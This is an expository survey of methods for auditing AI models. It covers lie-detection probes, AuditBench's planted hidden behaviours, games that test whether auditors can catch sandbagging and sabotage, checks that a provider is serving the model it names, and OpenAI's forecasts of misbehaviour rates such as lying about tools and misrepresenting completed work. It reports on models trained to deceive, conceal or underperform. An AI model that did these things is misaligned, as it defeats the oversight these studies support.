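| Lies | First internal layer adds 0.13; each further layer adds 0.01 or less | Add 0.17 without internal layers, 0.06 with them | Adds at most 0.035 when data is plentiful |

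A fairness gap depends on a model's outputs, so it makes sense that access to the model's internals adds little to an auditor's estimate of it. More queries make the estimate more precise. If the model approves about half of the cases and an auditor compares two random cases from each group, the estimated gap has a standard error of 50 percentage points. With 50 cases from each group, the standard error is 10 points. The experiment covered roughly this range, from 4 to 100 queries.

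Substituted answers gave the opposite result. Probes that saw only a yes-or-no verdict scored about 0.50, regardless of their size or number of queries, because the verdict alone doesn't show which case produced it. Seeing the model's confidence added 0.08, and the internal layer nearest the output added 0.06. The middle layer added almost nothing, but the layer nearest the input added another 0.05, probably because it still carried traces of the case that actually entered the model. The average score was still only about 0.69. The experiment also assumed that the developer would hand over the true internal activity for the substituted case. Goyal and colleagues point out that faking several layers convincingly is harder than flipping an answer, but they did not test a developer who tried.

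For detecting lies, more transcripts partly made up for missing access to the model's internal layers. A probe with 3,000 transcripts and no internal layers scored 0.90 on average, slightly below a probe with 100 transcripts and one layer, which scored 0.92. A probe with 3,000 transcripts and one layer scored 0.98. A developer that refuses to open up a whole model could therefore provide most of what this kind of audit needs by sharing a single layer.

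That trade-off would not suit every model. Probes using only the text scored 0.91 on Gemma and 0.78 on Mistral, and full access added 0.08 for Gemma and 0.21 for Mistral. Mistral was also the only model where deeper layers kept improving the results and where extra data could fully replace internal access. A rule that set the right level of access for Gemma could therefore give auditors too little access to Mistral.

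Some of the published results come from whichever of the 64 runs scored best on the test data. A real auditor would not know the right answers, so could not identify that run. However, a better-designed probe might do more with the same resources.

### Lie detectors on unfamiliar lies

Goyal and colleagues had trained their lie-detection probes on one kind of lie, in which the model was instructed to deceive the user about simple true-or-false statements. They then tested the probes on three other kinds without retraining them. In the first, the model claimed not to know something because the user had said they meant harm. In the second, under similar pressure, it chose a different answer than it normally did. In the third, it claimed the opposite of its usual description of itself.

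With the most data and full access, the average score fell from 0.99 on the familiar kind to 0.67 on the new ones. For the changed answers, the scores on Llama and Mistral were 0.49 and 0.47, no better than guessing.

Deeper access did not reliably improve scores. On the changed answers, scores were highest when the probe received only the probabilities of the model's words, and they fell modestly as the researchers added internal layers. On the other two kinds, more access generally improved the score, but by less than it did on familiar lies. Once the probes had access to internal layers, using more than about 560 transcripts made them better at detecting the familiar lies but slightly worse, on average, at the unfamiliar ones. Only larger probes helped consistently, and a 25-fold increase in size raised the score by just 0.03.

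This is probably because the probes had partly learned to recognise when a model had been instructed to lie. Such instructions leave traces in the model's internal layers that are missing when a lie arises in some other way. On Llama, the score fell least for the false self-descriptions, where the model's instructions could also tell it to lie. An assessor who develops a detector on easy examples and then gains deeper access could therefore end up with one that is worse at catching the lies that matter.

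*Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026), by researchers at Britain's AI Security Institute, found a similar drop with different detectors. The researchers tested the detectors first on 31 models instructed to lie, then on 13 models they had trained to hide something. They measured balanced accuracy, the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest replies cleared. For the three detectors that relied on internal activity or word probabilities, median balanced accuracy fell from 0.81–0.85 to 0.50–0.65.

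A detector with a balanced accuracy of 0.65 might catch 65 per cent of lies and wrongly flag 35 per cent of honest replies. If one reply in 100 were a lie, fewer than two in every 100 flagged replies would be lies. A fourth method, in which another model read the target's written reasoning, scored much higher, at 0.82, but the researchers had selected models whose reasoning revealed the lie, which gave this method an advantage.

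Cooney and colleagues also rechecked an earlier detector that had reportedly caught at least 96 per cent of lies while flagging 1 per cent of honest replies. They found a discrepancy in how its code set the alarm threshold, and after they corrected it, the detector caught 73 per cent of lies.

### A benchmark of auditing tools

A test on one model with one hidden aim is weak evidence about auditors in general. AuditBench, which Sheshadri and colleagues released in February 2026, has 56 target models, each with one of 14 planted behaviours, such as flattering users, inventing citations or quietly favouring Russia's interests. The researchers built four models for each behaviour. They trained each model on either conversations that demonstrated the behaviour or documents that described it, then trained it not to admit to the behaviour, using either the more or the less effective of two methods.

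The auditor was an AI agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small commercial model. It investigated each target, then made ten guesses about the planted behaviour. It succeeded if any guess was right. The researchers repeated this 16 times for each combination of model and tool set.

The agent succeeded 35.5 per cent of the time with ordinary chat alone and 58 per cent with the best tool. That tool used a second AI model to write many varied text fragments, which the target then continued outside the usual chat format. A model may reveal there what it has learned to hide in conversation. When the agent had to write the fragments itself, it did no better than with chat, and in two-thirds of those runs it never used the tool.

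Tools that read the target's internals did less well, which is hard to reconcile with the results of the 2025 game. On the models that learned from documents and had the weaker concealment training, these tools raised the average success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 per cent. On models with the stronger concealment training, they lowered it by three or four percentage points. The agent often used the evidence badly. For a model that cheated on programming tests, a sparse autoencoder found features related to programming competitions, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles. Another tool, meant to make the target more honest, often made it admit to faults it did not have, and the agent succeeded only 22.3 per cent of the time when using it.

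How the researchers had made the target model affected the results as much as the choice of tool did. On the easiest type of model, the agent found the behaviour 51.3 per cent of the time averaged across tools, and 86.6 per cent of the time with the best tool. On the hardest type, the average was 22.2 per cent, and no tool beat ordinary chat by more than about two percentage points. An auditor could therefore advertise very different success rates depending on which type of model and tool it chose to report.

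AuditBench's success rates also do not account for wrong accusations. Every target has a planted behaviour and the agent gets ten guesses, so it can make nine wrong accusations without penalty.

### Counting false alarms

In one test in *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities* (2026), an AI auditor read 50 answers from a Llama model in which nobody had planted a quirk. When the prompt forbade the model to deny having goals, the auditor correctly reported no hidden quirk in only 8 per cent of trials, compared with 49 and 53 per cent under two other prompts. The false alarms under the first prompt typically described a vague aim of keeping users engaged, which an experienced reviewer might discount.

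Suppose an auditor correctly names the fault in 58 per cent of faulty models, the best overall rate in AuditBench, and wrongly reports a fault in half of sound ones. Among 1,000 models, 100 of them faulty, it would make 58 correct accusations and 450 false ones, so about one accusation in nine would be right. The two rates come from different experiments, so this is only an illustration, but it shows why an auditor's success rate needs to be reported with its false-alarm rate.

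Human auditors also raise false alarms. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a game that the AI Security Institute ran to test whether auditors could detect sandbagging, which is when a model deliberately does worse on a test than it could. Sandbagging could make a dangerous model look harmless. One team prepared five models, two that sandbagged and three that did not, and gave some of them odd but harmless habits to mislead the auditors. The auditors had 160 working hours to study the models but could not train them further. They correctly identified one sandbagger, but they cleared the other and wrongly accused all three models that did not sandbag.

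The auditors then had another 80 hours and permission to train the models. They caught the sandbagging model they had missed, but were no longer confident enough to flag the one they had caught before. They still flagged two of the three sound models. Detection stayed at 50 per cent, and false alarms fell from 100 to 67 per cent. With so few models, neither figure is a reliable estimate of a rate. Catching one out of two is statistically compatible with a true detection rate anywhere from about 1 to 99 per cent, and Taylor and colleagues decline to estimate one.

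Taylor and colleagues' most useful finding was that training a sandbagging model on a single correct answer to a test question restored its full performance on that test. The same training sometimes improved models that were not sandbagging, so an improvement did not prove that a model had been underperforming deliberately. This matters little to an assessor who mainly wants to know what a model can do. But they warn that models which underperform because of a planted trigger may be easier to restore than models that do so in pursuit of a goal.

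An auditing game at Anthropic went much better. For *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5 to sabotage the company's work and mixed them with two sound versions. An automated agent produced about 2,100 test transcripts per model. Given two hours to review the results, a researcher classified all five models correctly. Tossing a coin for each model would achieve this once in 32 tries on average.

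The agent's scores and summary exposed only one of the three saboteurs. It had usually flagged the incriminating transcripts individually, but averaging their scores with thousands of others hid them. The researcher found the other two saboteurs by reading the transcripts with the most worrying scores.

The result was probably better mainly because these models had not been trained to hide what they did, whereas the sandbaggers had learned to imitate a weaker model. The auditor was also an Anthropic employee who audits the company's real models, and an outsider with less experience of them might do worse.

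### From planted faults to natural ones

Faults in commercial models come from huge and varied training data, whereas experimenters deliberately train in the faults they test for and document them. The faults in commercial models may be easier or harder to find than planted ones.

There is good evidence that planted faults can be too easy to find. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) compared 33 models with planted faults to the original models they were made from. Even on unrelated text, the differences in internal activity revealed what the extra training had been about. Training on broader data would leave much weaker traces. An outside assessor of a commercial product may also have no fault-free original to compare it with.

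Szablewski and colleagues directly tested how training affects how easily a quirk can be found. They planted three harmless quirks in small models: false beliefs about baking cakes, a preference for Italian food, and a habit of mentioning submarines when discussing military subjects. They planted each quirk in seven ways and adjusted the training so that it appeared about equally often in each version. Four interpretability tools still found the quirk much more easily in some versions than in others. It was often harder to find when the researchers had blended it into one of the model's original training stages, which is closer to how a natural fault would arise. It was generally harder still to find in models that had learned it by imitating another model's answers.

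Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, found the opposite effect, in which crude training can damage a model so badly that the fault becomes harder to find. Some models that had learned to answer only "yes" or "no" could no longer explain a decision, which gave the auditor less evidence. They also re-examined 19 models from Szablewski and colleagues' collection and found that one interpretability tool worked better the more a model's general knowledge and conversation resembled the original model's. On this evidence, some experiments make auditors look less capable than they are.

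Together, the two findings mean that a catch rate applies only to the particular way the faults were planted, and no one knows how to convert it into a rate for faults that arise naturally. Littlewood and Strigini encountered the same problem with software that moved to a new environment.

Some planted faults may not match their labels. A model trained to say the sky is green is lying only if it believes otherwise, and the training may have changed its belief as well as its answer. Cooney and colleagues examined seven families of supposedly deceptive models and found limited evidence that the models held the beliefs they were meant to be hiding. A lie detector may therefore fail on such a model because the model isn't lying.

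Auditors in these games also have help that real assessors lack. The AuditBench agent is told that there is a planted behaviour to find. In the sandbagging game, the auditors knew which kind of fault to look for and on which tests it might appear. Goyal and colleagues trained their probes on hundreds or thousands of labelled examples. An assessor of a commercial system does not know whether it has a serious fault, and has to decide when to stop looking.

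Most of the target models are also small or dated. Goyal and colleagues' classifiers take five numbers as input, and Szablewski and colleagues worked with models of about a billion parameters. AuditBench's main results come from Llama 3.3 70B, and Cooney and colleagues note that it now ranks below a reasoning model with 2 billion parameters. Only Anthropic's sabotage game used a recent commercial model, and it included just five versions of that model.

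Larger models are not always harder to audit. Cooney and colleagues found that all their detectors became better at catching lies the target models were told to tell as those models became more capable. It is unknown whether this also holds for lies that models have learned to hide, because the study's 13 trained models all came from two similar 27-billion-parameter models. Sheshadri and colleagues recommend testing every auditing tool on many kinds of planted fault, because nobody knows which kind will most resemble the faults of future models.

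## Repeated tests of public AI systems from outside

Anyone with an account can put the same questions to a public AI system every month and compare the answers. The tester needs no agreement with the developer and can publish any result. Explaining a difference between two months is harder, because the system or the test may have changed, or the answers may differ by chance.

In a repeated test, the tester keeps the wording of the questions fixed, and asks each one several times because a language model's answers vary between runs. The tester also records the date, the exact version name and every adjustable setting. The grading method has to stay the same too. If another AI model does the grading, its developer may update it between rounds, so a careful tester keeps the old answers and regrades them with the updated model.

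Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, borrows further checks from laboratory measurement. The tester compares two samples from one unchanged model to measure how much they differ by chance, then tests copies altered by known amounts to find the smallest change the test can detect. A tester who finds no change should report how large a change the test could have missed. In Kaplan's hypothetical study, a model's rate of misaligned answers rises from 0.4 to 0.9 per cent. With 1,000 answers in each round, that would be 4 cases against 9, a difference that chance could easily produce. Six rewordings of one question also should not be counted as six independent questions.

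Testers who use only a model's default settings can miss harmful changes in its behavior. Kaplan trained copies of Qwen3.5-9B, a small reasoning model, on medical advice, varying how much of it was subtly harmful. With written reasoning on, which is the default, the answers looked no worse than those of a copy trained only on sound advice, even when three-quarters of the advice was harmful. With reasoning off, the answers got steadily worse as the harmful share grew.

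### The 2023 study of ChatGPT

The best-known repeated test also shows how such tests can mislead. *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the models then behind ChatGPT.

| Measure | GPT-4, March → June | GPT-3.5, March → June |
|---|---|---|
| Correctly called a number prime or composite | 84.0% → 51.1% | 49.6% → 76.2% |
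| Answered sensitive questions | 21% → 5% | 2% → 8% |
| Answered them when given a "jailbreak" prompt meant to defeat safeguards | 78% → 31% | 100% → 96% |
| Wrote code that passed its tests as delivered | 52% → 10% | 22% → 2% |
| Wrote code that passed after removal of extra text | 52% → 70% | 46% → 48% |

GPT-3.5 answered 27 per cent of the questions on an opinion survey differently in June than in March. Chance does not explain changes this large. When Chen and colleagues ran each version twice, answers differed between runs on 2.8 per cent of questions for the March version and 7.0 per cent for the June version. A steady overall score can also hide many changed answers. GPT-4's accuracy on a medical exam fell by only about 4 percentage points, but 12 per cent of its answers changed.

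Narayanan and Kapoor (2023), in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, argued that the study by Chen and colleagues showed a change in GPT-4's behaviour but gave no evidence of the lost ability that many readers took it to prove. The coding result shows this most clearly. The June version of GPT-4 wrapped its code in formatting marks that stopped it from running, and in the first version of the study, Chen and colleagues did not check whether the code inside was correct. When they later removed the marks, they found that GPT-4 had improved.

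Chen and colleagues' arithmetic test at first included only prime numbers. A model that calls every number composite scores zero on such a test and 50 per cent on one with equal numbers of primes and composites. When Narayanan and Kapoor added 500 composite numbers, most of the apparent loss of accuracy disappeared. GPT-4 had almost always guessed "prime" in March and almost always guessed "composite" in June.

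Chen and colleagues then added 500 composites of their own and still found a fall from 84 to 51 per cent. The two results probably differ because the teams used different composites. Chen and colleagues drew theirs at random from the numbers between 1,000 and 20,000, and about 95 per cent of the composites in that range have a factor below 30. Narayanan and Kapoor excluded every number with such a factor. The March version could identify even numbers and multiples of five, so it would have done well on the random composites and badly on Narayanan and Kapoor's. Whether GPT-4 appeared to have lost a skill depended on the choice of composites, which few readers of either result would have noticed.

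The June version had also stopped following the instruction to work step by step, and its average reply shrank from 638 characters to 4. Working step by step had raised the March version's accuracy from 60 to 84 per cent. Much of the fall in accuracy therefore came from a change in behaviour, which another prompt might have reversed. A business whose software depends on the old prompt would still have a problem. In Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time*, Vishal Misra, a computer scientist at Columbia University, describes how a whole application "starts misbehaving" when the model beneath it changes.

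Chen and colleagues showed, as they intended, that large drift can happen on simple tasks, but they did not measure how much drift is typical. *ChatLog* (2023) asked ChatGPT questions from 21 standard benchmarks every month, and some of them daily. It found mostly small shifts, which Chen and colleagues report as below 5 per cent.

### Is the provider serving the model it names?

Chen and colleagues knew which versions they were testing because OpenAI labelled them. Often, though, testers can't be sure the label is accurate, because many people reach a model through another company, which can save money by storing the model's weights less precisely or by substituting a cheaper model.

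*Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) describes a statistical test that compares a provider's service with a trusted copy of the model. The null hypothesis is that both give the same answers to the same prompts with the same probabilities. The tester collects about ten answers to each of 20 to 25 prompts from each source and compares them character by character. If the null hypothesis is true, the provider's answers should resemble the trusted copy's about as closely as the trusted copy's answers resemble one another. The tester rejects the null hypothesis when the difference is larger than chance would plausibly produce.

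In simulations, the test detected a median of 77.4 per cent of altered models. Gao and colleagues then used it on 31 services offering Meta's Llama models in the summer of 2024, at a cost of less than a dollar per audit, and flagged 11. They had set the false-alarm rate at 1 per cent, so if all 31 services had run Meta's models unaltered, the test would on average have flagged fewer than one. Some flagged services differed from Meta's published model as much as a different model would.

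A flag does not prove cheating, because honest providers also run models differently. For example, they may add their own standing instructions or discourage the model from repeating itself. *AgentProv* (2026) warns that such instructions alone can cause a test based on text to flag an honest provider, and proposes comparing which software tools the model chooses. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) could distinguish copies of the same model run at two levels of precision, but each copy came from a different provider, so some other difference between the providers could explain the result.

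One solution is to widen the null hypothesis to cover every legitimate way of running the model, but the test then loses much of its power. In *API-TAIL*, TokenRhythm Technologies (2026) recalibrated two older tests this way, one from Gao and colleagues and one from *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025). The company then simulated providers that secretly sent 10 per cent of requests to a cheaper model. With 200 requests and short answers, neither test detected any of these providers.

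API-TAIL's method measures how surprising each answer would be if the named model had written it. It corrects for any shift that affects all the answers alike, such as a different temperature (the setting for how randomly a model picks its words), then counts the answers that still look unusual. In tests with 200 requests, when a different model answered 10 per cent of them, the method detected the substitution at least 69 per cent of the time in 13 of 16 set-ups. The false alarm rate was below 7 per cent on each of 26 services that made no substitutions. In one set-up, where the substitute was the previous release of the same model, the method detected no substitutions. It also requires running a copy of the named model, so it cannot check closed models such as GPT or Claude.

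For closed models, the only trusted reference is the developer's own service. In *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026) ask both the reseller's service and the developer's to pick from short lists of letters, numbers or colours. Models differ in which items they pick most often. In tests with 16 models, 250 requests, costing at most about five cents, were usually enough to detect that one model had been completely replaced by another. Changed settings could again produce a false accusation. A reseller that recognised the questions could also send them to the genuine model and use a different one for all other requests.

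These swaps can corrupt other people's safety research. Researchers in places where developers do not sell access, such as China, often turn to unofficial resellers. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) identified 17 resellers used in 187 academic papers. Of 24 services tested from three of these resellers, 11 failed an identity check. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 84 per cent on medical exam questions through Google and about 37 per cent through the resellers. Under one jailbreak attack, its harmfulness score was 0.90 through Google and about 0.67 through the resellers, so a safety researcher using one of the resellers would have understated the danger.

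Zhang and colleagues also measured the error rates of their methods on six services they had built, half of them dishonest. The identity check wrongly flagged 3 per cent of honest cases and missed 5 per cent of substitutions. The equality test wrongly flagged 4.7 per cent and missed 18.7 per cent. The trial was small, but few tests of public systems have measured error rates.

### Watching for unannounced changes

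A tester can also compare a service's current performance with its past performance, but ordinary benchmarks make this expensive. One project that tested five models four times a day stopped after 40 days because it cost $5 a day.

Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, found a much cheaper way to detect changes in AI services. Every hour they sent each service the single letter "x" and recorded the probabilities it reported for the first piece of text in its reply. At typical prices this costs about 14 cents a year per service. Over more than four months they watched 189 services and found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them in openly available models and none at OpenAI. It is uncertain how many were real. When the researchers asked providers about some of the earlier ones, xAI and Fireworks did not reply, and Lambda and Nebius declined to give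 details. The method works only on services that report probabilities, which made up 23 per cent of those the researchers could reach.

Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, detect changes to a model using only the text of its replies. They search for prompts on which two first words are almost exactly tied, so that the model sometimes gives one and sometimes the other, even at the lowest randomness setting. A tiny change to the model tends to break the tie, and it then gives the same word every time. In 23 days of daily checks on 53 services, they found eight lasting changes. One matched a public notice from the provider Together AI, which had redirected requests for one Mistral model to a different one twice its size.

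These alarms are sensitive, but they do not show whether a change matters, since new hardware can set one off as easily as a new model. They work best as a cheap way to decide when to run a fuller test. They can also miss faults that affect only some requests. In 2025, bugs at Anthropic degraded Claude's answers for weeks before anyone identified them, and at the peak they affected 16 per cent of requests to Claude Sonnet 4. A fault on that scale would probably shift the daily averages too little to cross this study's threshold for a lasting change.

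An AI system's behaviour can change considerably while its name stays the same. Kaplan cites a 2026 study by Kirgis and colleagues that tested ChatGPT-5 twice, two months apart, and found that the balance of harmful to helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed.

### How AI assistants answer questions about the news

The tests so far mostly ask artificial questions, but public broadcasters have repeatedly tested AI assistants on news, which people really use them for. The BBC published the first round in February 2025. The European Broadcasting Union (EBU) brought together 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries for the second, *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025). They put news questions in 14 languages to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. Journalists from the participating broadcasters graded more than 3,000 answers, according to Security Management's *With AI News Summaries,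 Verify Then Trust*.

The Sofia Globe reported the headline figure that the assistants misrepresented the news 45 per cent of the time. According to the EBU's announcement, reprinted by Library Learning Space, 31 per cent of answers had serious sourcing problems, such as missing or misleading attributions, and 20 per cent had major accuracy problems. Gemini did worst, with significant problems in 76 per cent of its answers. If each assistant supplied a quarter of the answers, the other three would have averaged about 35 per cent. The overall figure is therefore a poor guide to how any one assistant performed.

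According to the announcement, there were "some improvements" since the BBC's first round, but error levels were still high. The overall results of the two rounds are not comparable, because the second added 21 broadcasters with their own languages and graders. Comparing only the BBC's own results is fairer but still rough. If the 3,000 answers were evenly divided, each broadcaster had about 136, and an error rate would have to change by about 12 percentage points between rounds of that size for chance to be an unlikely explanation. The correct answers to news questions can also change between rounds. If an election brings in a new prime minister, an assistant using an out-of-date source would start to answer "Who is the prime minister?" incorrectly.

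The graders were better qualified than most AI judges, but they had a stake in the results. They work for publishers, and EBU and BBC argue in the same report that publishers need more control over how AI assistants use their content. Outsiders could check whether this affected the grades by having people with no stake regrade a sample of the answers without knowing which assistant wrote them. In October 2025, EBU (2025) said it was looking for ways to continue the research on a rolling basis.

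### What outsiders can and cannot learn this way

The great strength of outside testing is that other people can check it. Chen and colleagues published all their prompts and answers, which let Narayanan and Kapoor find the flaw in the arithmetic test and rerun it. Outsiders can't do this when a developer tests its own product privately.

Publishing the questions also makes them less reliable for testing later models, because they can end up in a model's training data and the model may then answer correctly from memory. Narayanan and Kapoor list this contamination among the hard problems in evaluating language models, and Vadlamani and colleagues compare deliberate gaming of benchmarks to Volkswagen's cheating on emissions tests. Because of contamination and gaming, a rising score on a fixed public test is weak evidence that models have improved.

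Chen and colleagues tried to avoid contamination by using 50 recent programming problems. Writing new questions for every round would prevent contamination, but the new questions might be harder or easier than the old ones. A tester could instead split one pool of questions at random, publish half and keep the rest private. If scores then rose only on the public half, contamination would be the likely reason. Even the private half is not fully secret, because the developer receives each question when the tester submits it.

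Test questions also differ from what people normally ask. Few users need a chatbot to identify prime numbers, so a 33-point fall on that task is almost no evidence of how often real users get a wrong answer. Estimating that requires samples of real conversations. Chat questions can also miss what a model does as an agent. Kaplan describes an experiment by MacDiarmid and colleagues in which safety training made a misaligned model look well behaved in chat tests, but it kept misbehaving in agentic tasks.

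Developers can make outside tests harder, though they cannot veto them. In September 2025, OpenAI began to require at least 16 tokens (pieces of text) in each reply from its GPT-4.1 models on OpenRouter, a popular gateway to many providers. Whatever the reason, this ruled out the one-token requests that had made hourly monitoring cheap on OpenRouter. Terms of service also restrict who can test. OpenAI warns that it may suspend accounts used from countries it does not serve, which leaves testers there with resellers whose models may not be genuine.

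Finally, outside testers see only the service they test. Three times in 2025, the chatbot Grok ran with altered standing instructions on the social network X. Someone testing the same model through a developer account, without those instructions, would have had no reason to notice. Outside testers also can't reach systems that a company uses only internally, including unreleased models and agents that write its code.

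## Samples of real use and forecasts checked after release

Outsiders who write their own test questions cannot tell how often ordinary users run into a fault, but a developer can estimate this by drawing a random sample of its users' conversations and counting the bad answers. It can only do this for a new model once people are using it.

*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes a method OpenAI has tried, which replays old conversations through a model the company has not yet released. This produces a numerical forecast that OpenAI can check against real use a few weeks later.

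### How the simulation works

Suppose someone spent three messages planning a trip with the old model, then asked what it would cost in euros. The simulation keeps the conversation up to and including that question, deletes the old model's answer and everything after it, and has the new model answer instead. OpenAI does this for a large random sample of recent conversations, after software has removed account details and other identifying information.

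An automated audit then searches the new answers for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody had listed. The researchers add anything important to their list, write grading instructions for each kind, and freeze them. Another AI model, GPT-5 Thinking, applies the instructions to the simulated answers, and the share it flags is the forecast. If OpenAI releases the model, GPT-5 Thinking grades a sample of real answers with the same instructions, and the researchers compare the share it flags with the forecast.

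Each simulated conversation contains only one new answer, so the method misses anything that develops as the user and the new model react to each other. In early experiments, simulating several turns did not noticeably improve the estimates.

### What OpenAI forecast for GPT-5.4

The study used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. About 700,000 were with GPT-5.4 and about 200,000 each with GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. The grader looked for 20 categories of misbehaviour. Eleven covered forbidden content, such as hate, help with violent crime, and replies that reinforce a user's delusions. The other nine mostly covered dishonesty, such as inventing facts or claiming to have finished a task. One of these nine was "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as though it had run a search.

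On March 6, 2026, before GPT-5.4 came out, the researchers filed their forecasts in a public registry along with three hypotheses:

- The forecasts would be more accurate than assuming that every rate stayed where it had been under GPT-5.2.
- They would be more accurate than forecasts derived from OpenAI's usual safety test, a set of difficult prompts that had made earlier models misbehave.
- No new kind of misbehaviour would occur more than about 3 times in 100,000 answers.

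The study's main results come from a second set of forecasts, which OpenAI made after the release. The researchers first made the simulation more realistic, then filed the new forecasts on April 20, the day before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes, so these forecasts were still blind. The March forecasts had not beaten either alternative by a statistically significant margin (p = 0.64 and p = 0.13).

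After seeing the outcomes, Williams and colleagues found two mistakes in the figures they had registered for comparison. One made the difficult prompts look like worse predictors than they were. The other was a copying error that put GPT-5.2's rate of fabricated facts at 74 per 100,000 instead of 267.7. They report the results before and after these corrections. They treat the corrected comparison with the difficult prompts (p = 0.047) as suggestive only, because they made the correction after seeing the data.

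### Which forecasts came true

These are some of the final figures, as rates per 100,000 answers.

| Behaviour | Real rate, GPT-5.2 | Forecast, GPT-5.4 | Real rate, GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Misrepresenting completed work | 256.0 | 281.2 | 259.1 |
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
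| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |
| Extremism | 0.9 | 1.3 | 4.6 |

The forecasts distinguished common behaviours from rare ones well. Across three models and 20 categories, forecast and real rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale, and the median error was 1.5-fold, according to OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026). With an error of that size, a behaviour that occurs 10 times per 100,000 would be forecast to occur 15 or about 7 times.

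GPT-5.2's own rates predicted GPT-5.4's about as well as the simulation did. The simulation was more accurate for 11 of the 20 categories, but its average score was slightly worse (p = 0.66), so the first hypothesis failed. The scoring rule gives most weight to common behaviours, and a few of them decided the result. Compared with GPT-5.2's rates, the simulation gained most on lying about tools, where it predicted a threefold rise, and lost about as much on fabricated facts. Its average score was slightly better than that of GPT-5.2's rates before the copying error was corrected.

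The simulation did better when rates changed a lot. Among forbidden-content categories whose real rate changed by at least 1.5 times from one model to the next, it predicted the direction correctly in 12 of 13 cases (92 per cent), compared with 7 of 13 (54 per cent) for the difficult prompts. Across all the tracked categories, the simulation's score for changes of that size was 84 per cent.

The scores of 92 per cent for the simulation and 54 per cent for the difficult prompts probably overstate the difference between them. Three of the difficult prompts' six misses concern extremism, where they drew no unsafe answers from any of the models and so could not predict a change in either direction. Without extremism, the simulation was right 9 times out of 10 and the difficult prompts 7 times. The percentages also cover only rates that changed by at least 1.5 times, and nobody knows before a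 release which rates those will be. Over all 27 forbidden-content comparisons, including the small changes, the simulation was right 20 times and the difficult prompts 16 times.

The same problem affects the comparison with GPT-5.2's rates. The simulation was more accurate than an assumption of no change for 8 of the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but that assumption is bound to be wrong by at least that factor there. For the other 9 categories, which changed less, the simulation was more accurate in only 3.

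The worst forecast was for calculator hacking, which was 21 times more common in real use than the simulation had predicted. Anyone relying on the forecast would have thought that the behavior had nearly disappeared in GPT-5.4, when it had become three times as common. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that errors this large limit how far anyone can rely on the method in its current form.

The third hypothesis held, since the audit found no new kind of misbehaviour in the 700,000 real conversations with GPT-5.4. The threshold of about 3 per 100,000 assumes that the audit detects anything that appears at least ten times. If it detected every case, the rule of three would lower the threshold to about 0.4 per 100,000. The evidence for the audit's sensitivity comes from one test on a simulated release of GPT-5.1, in which it found calculator hacking, a behaviour that first appeared in that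 model. But this was an easy test, because the researchers already knew about the behaviour and OpenAI reports that it was the most frequent misaligned behaviour in the whole study.

### Errors from the simulation and errors from old conversations

A forecast can be wrong because the simulated environment differs from the real ChatGPT, or because people ask the new model different things than they asked the old one. Williams and colleagues separated these causes by also running GPT-5.4 on users' real conversations with GPT-5.4. This run used questions people had asked the new model, so any remaining gap between the simulated and real rates came from the environment. They measured the effect of using older conversations by comparing this run with the original forecast, which used conversations from GPT-5.2.

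The two errors multiply. If an unrealistic environment halves a rate and outdated conversations double it, the forecast will be exactly right by luck. A single accurate forecast is therefore weak evidence that the method works.

For GPT-5.4, the largest errors came from the environment. With a perfect environment, the worst error would have been about 2.5-fold instead of 21-fold. The researchers suspect the main cause was generating the answers with different software from the software that serves ChatGPT users, a mismatch they have since fixed. Web searches and other tools are harder to reproduce because their results change over time.

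A developer can measure the environment error before a release by simulating a model that is already in use. OpenAI now does this, and its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), a safety report published with the model, gives a median environment error of 1.2-fold for forbidden content and 1.5-fold for misaligned behaviour. Nobody can measure the error from changed conversations until people use the new model. This error was small between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, which people used in similar ways, but Williams and colleagues warn that a model with major new abilities could change what people ask for.

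### Rates that move while the model stays the same

The researchers also tracked misbehaviour week by week. For the typical category, the rate varied more while a single model was in service than it changed from one model to the next. A new model made the larger difference only among the quarter of categories whose rates changed most.

Some of that variation may come from OpenAI, which changed ChatGPT's standing instructions and made other adjustments while each model was in use. Users' habits also shift with the seasons and the news. Chance probably contributes too, because weekly samples are small. If the 200,000 conversations with GPT-5.2 were spread evenly over the seven weeks of sampling, a behaviour with a rate of 10 per 100,000 would appear only about three times a week.

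Even so, the finding suggests that an assessor who compares the week before an update with the week after could mistake ordinary variation for an effect of the update. Comparing several weeks on each side is safer. Brundage and colleagues propose that audit findings should lapse when the version or settings change, but a rise in misbehaviour that came only from users would not trigger a lapse.

An assessor with access to the system could tell these causes apart by replaying the same set of conversations every week. If the rate rises on that set, the system has changed, but if it rises only in live traffic, users have probably changed what they ask. Williams and colleagues conclude that conversations from the last few weeks before a release may work better for forecasting than the longer periods they used.

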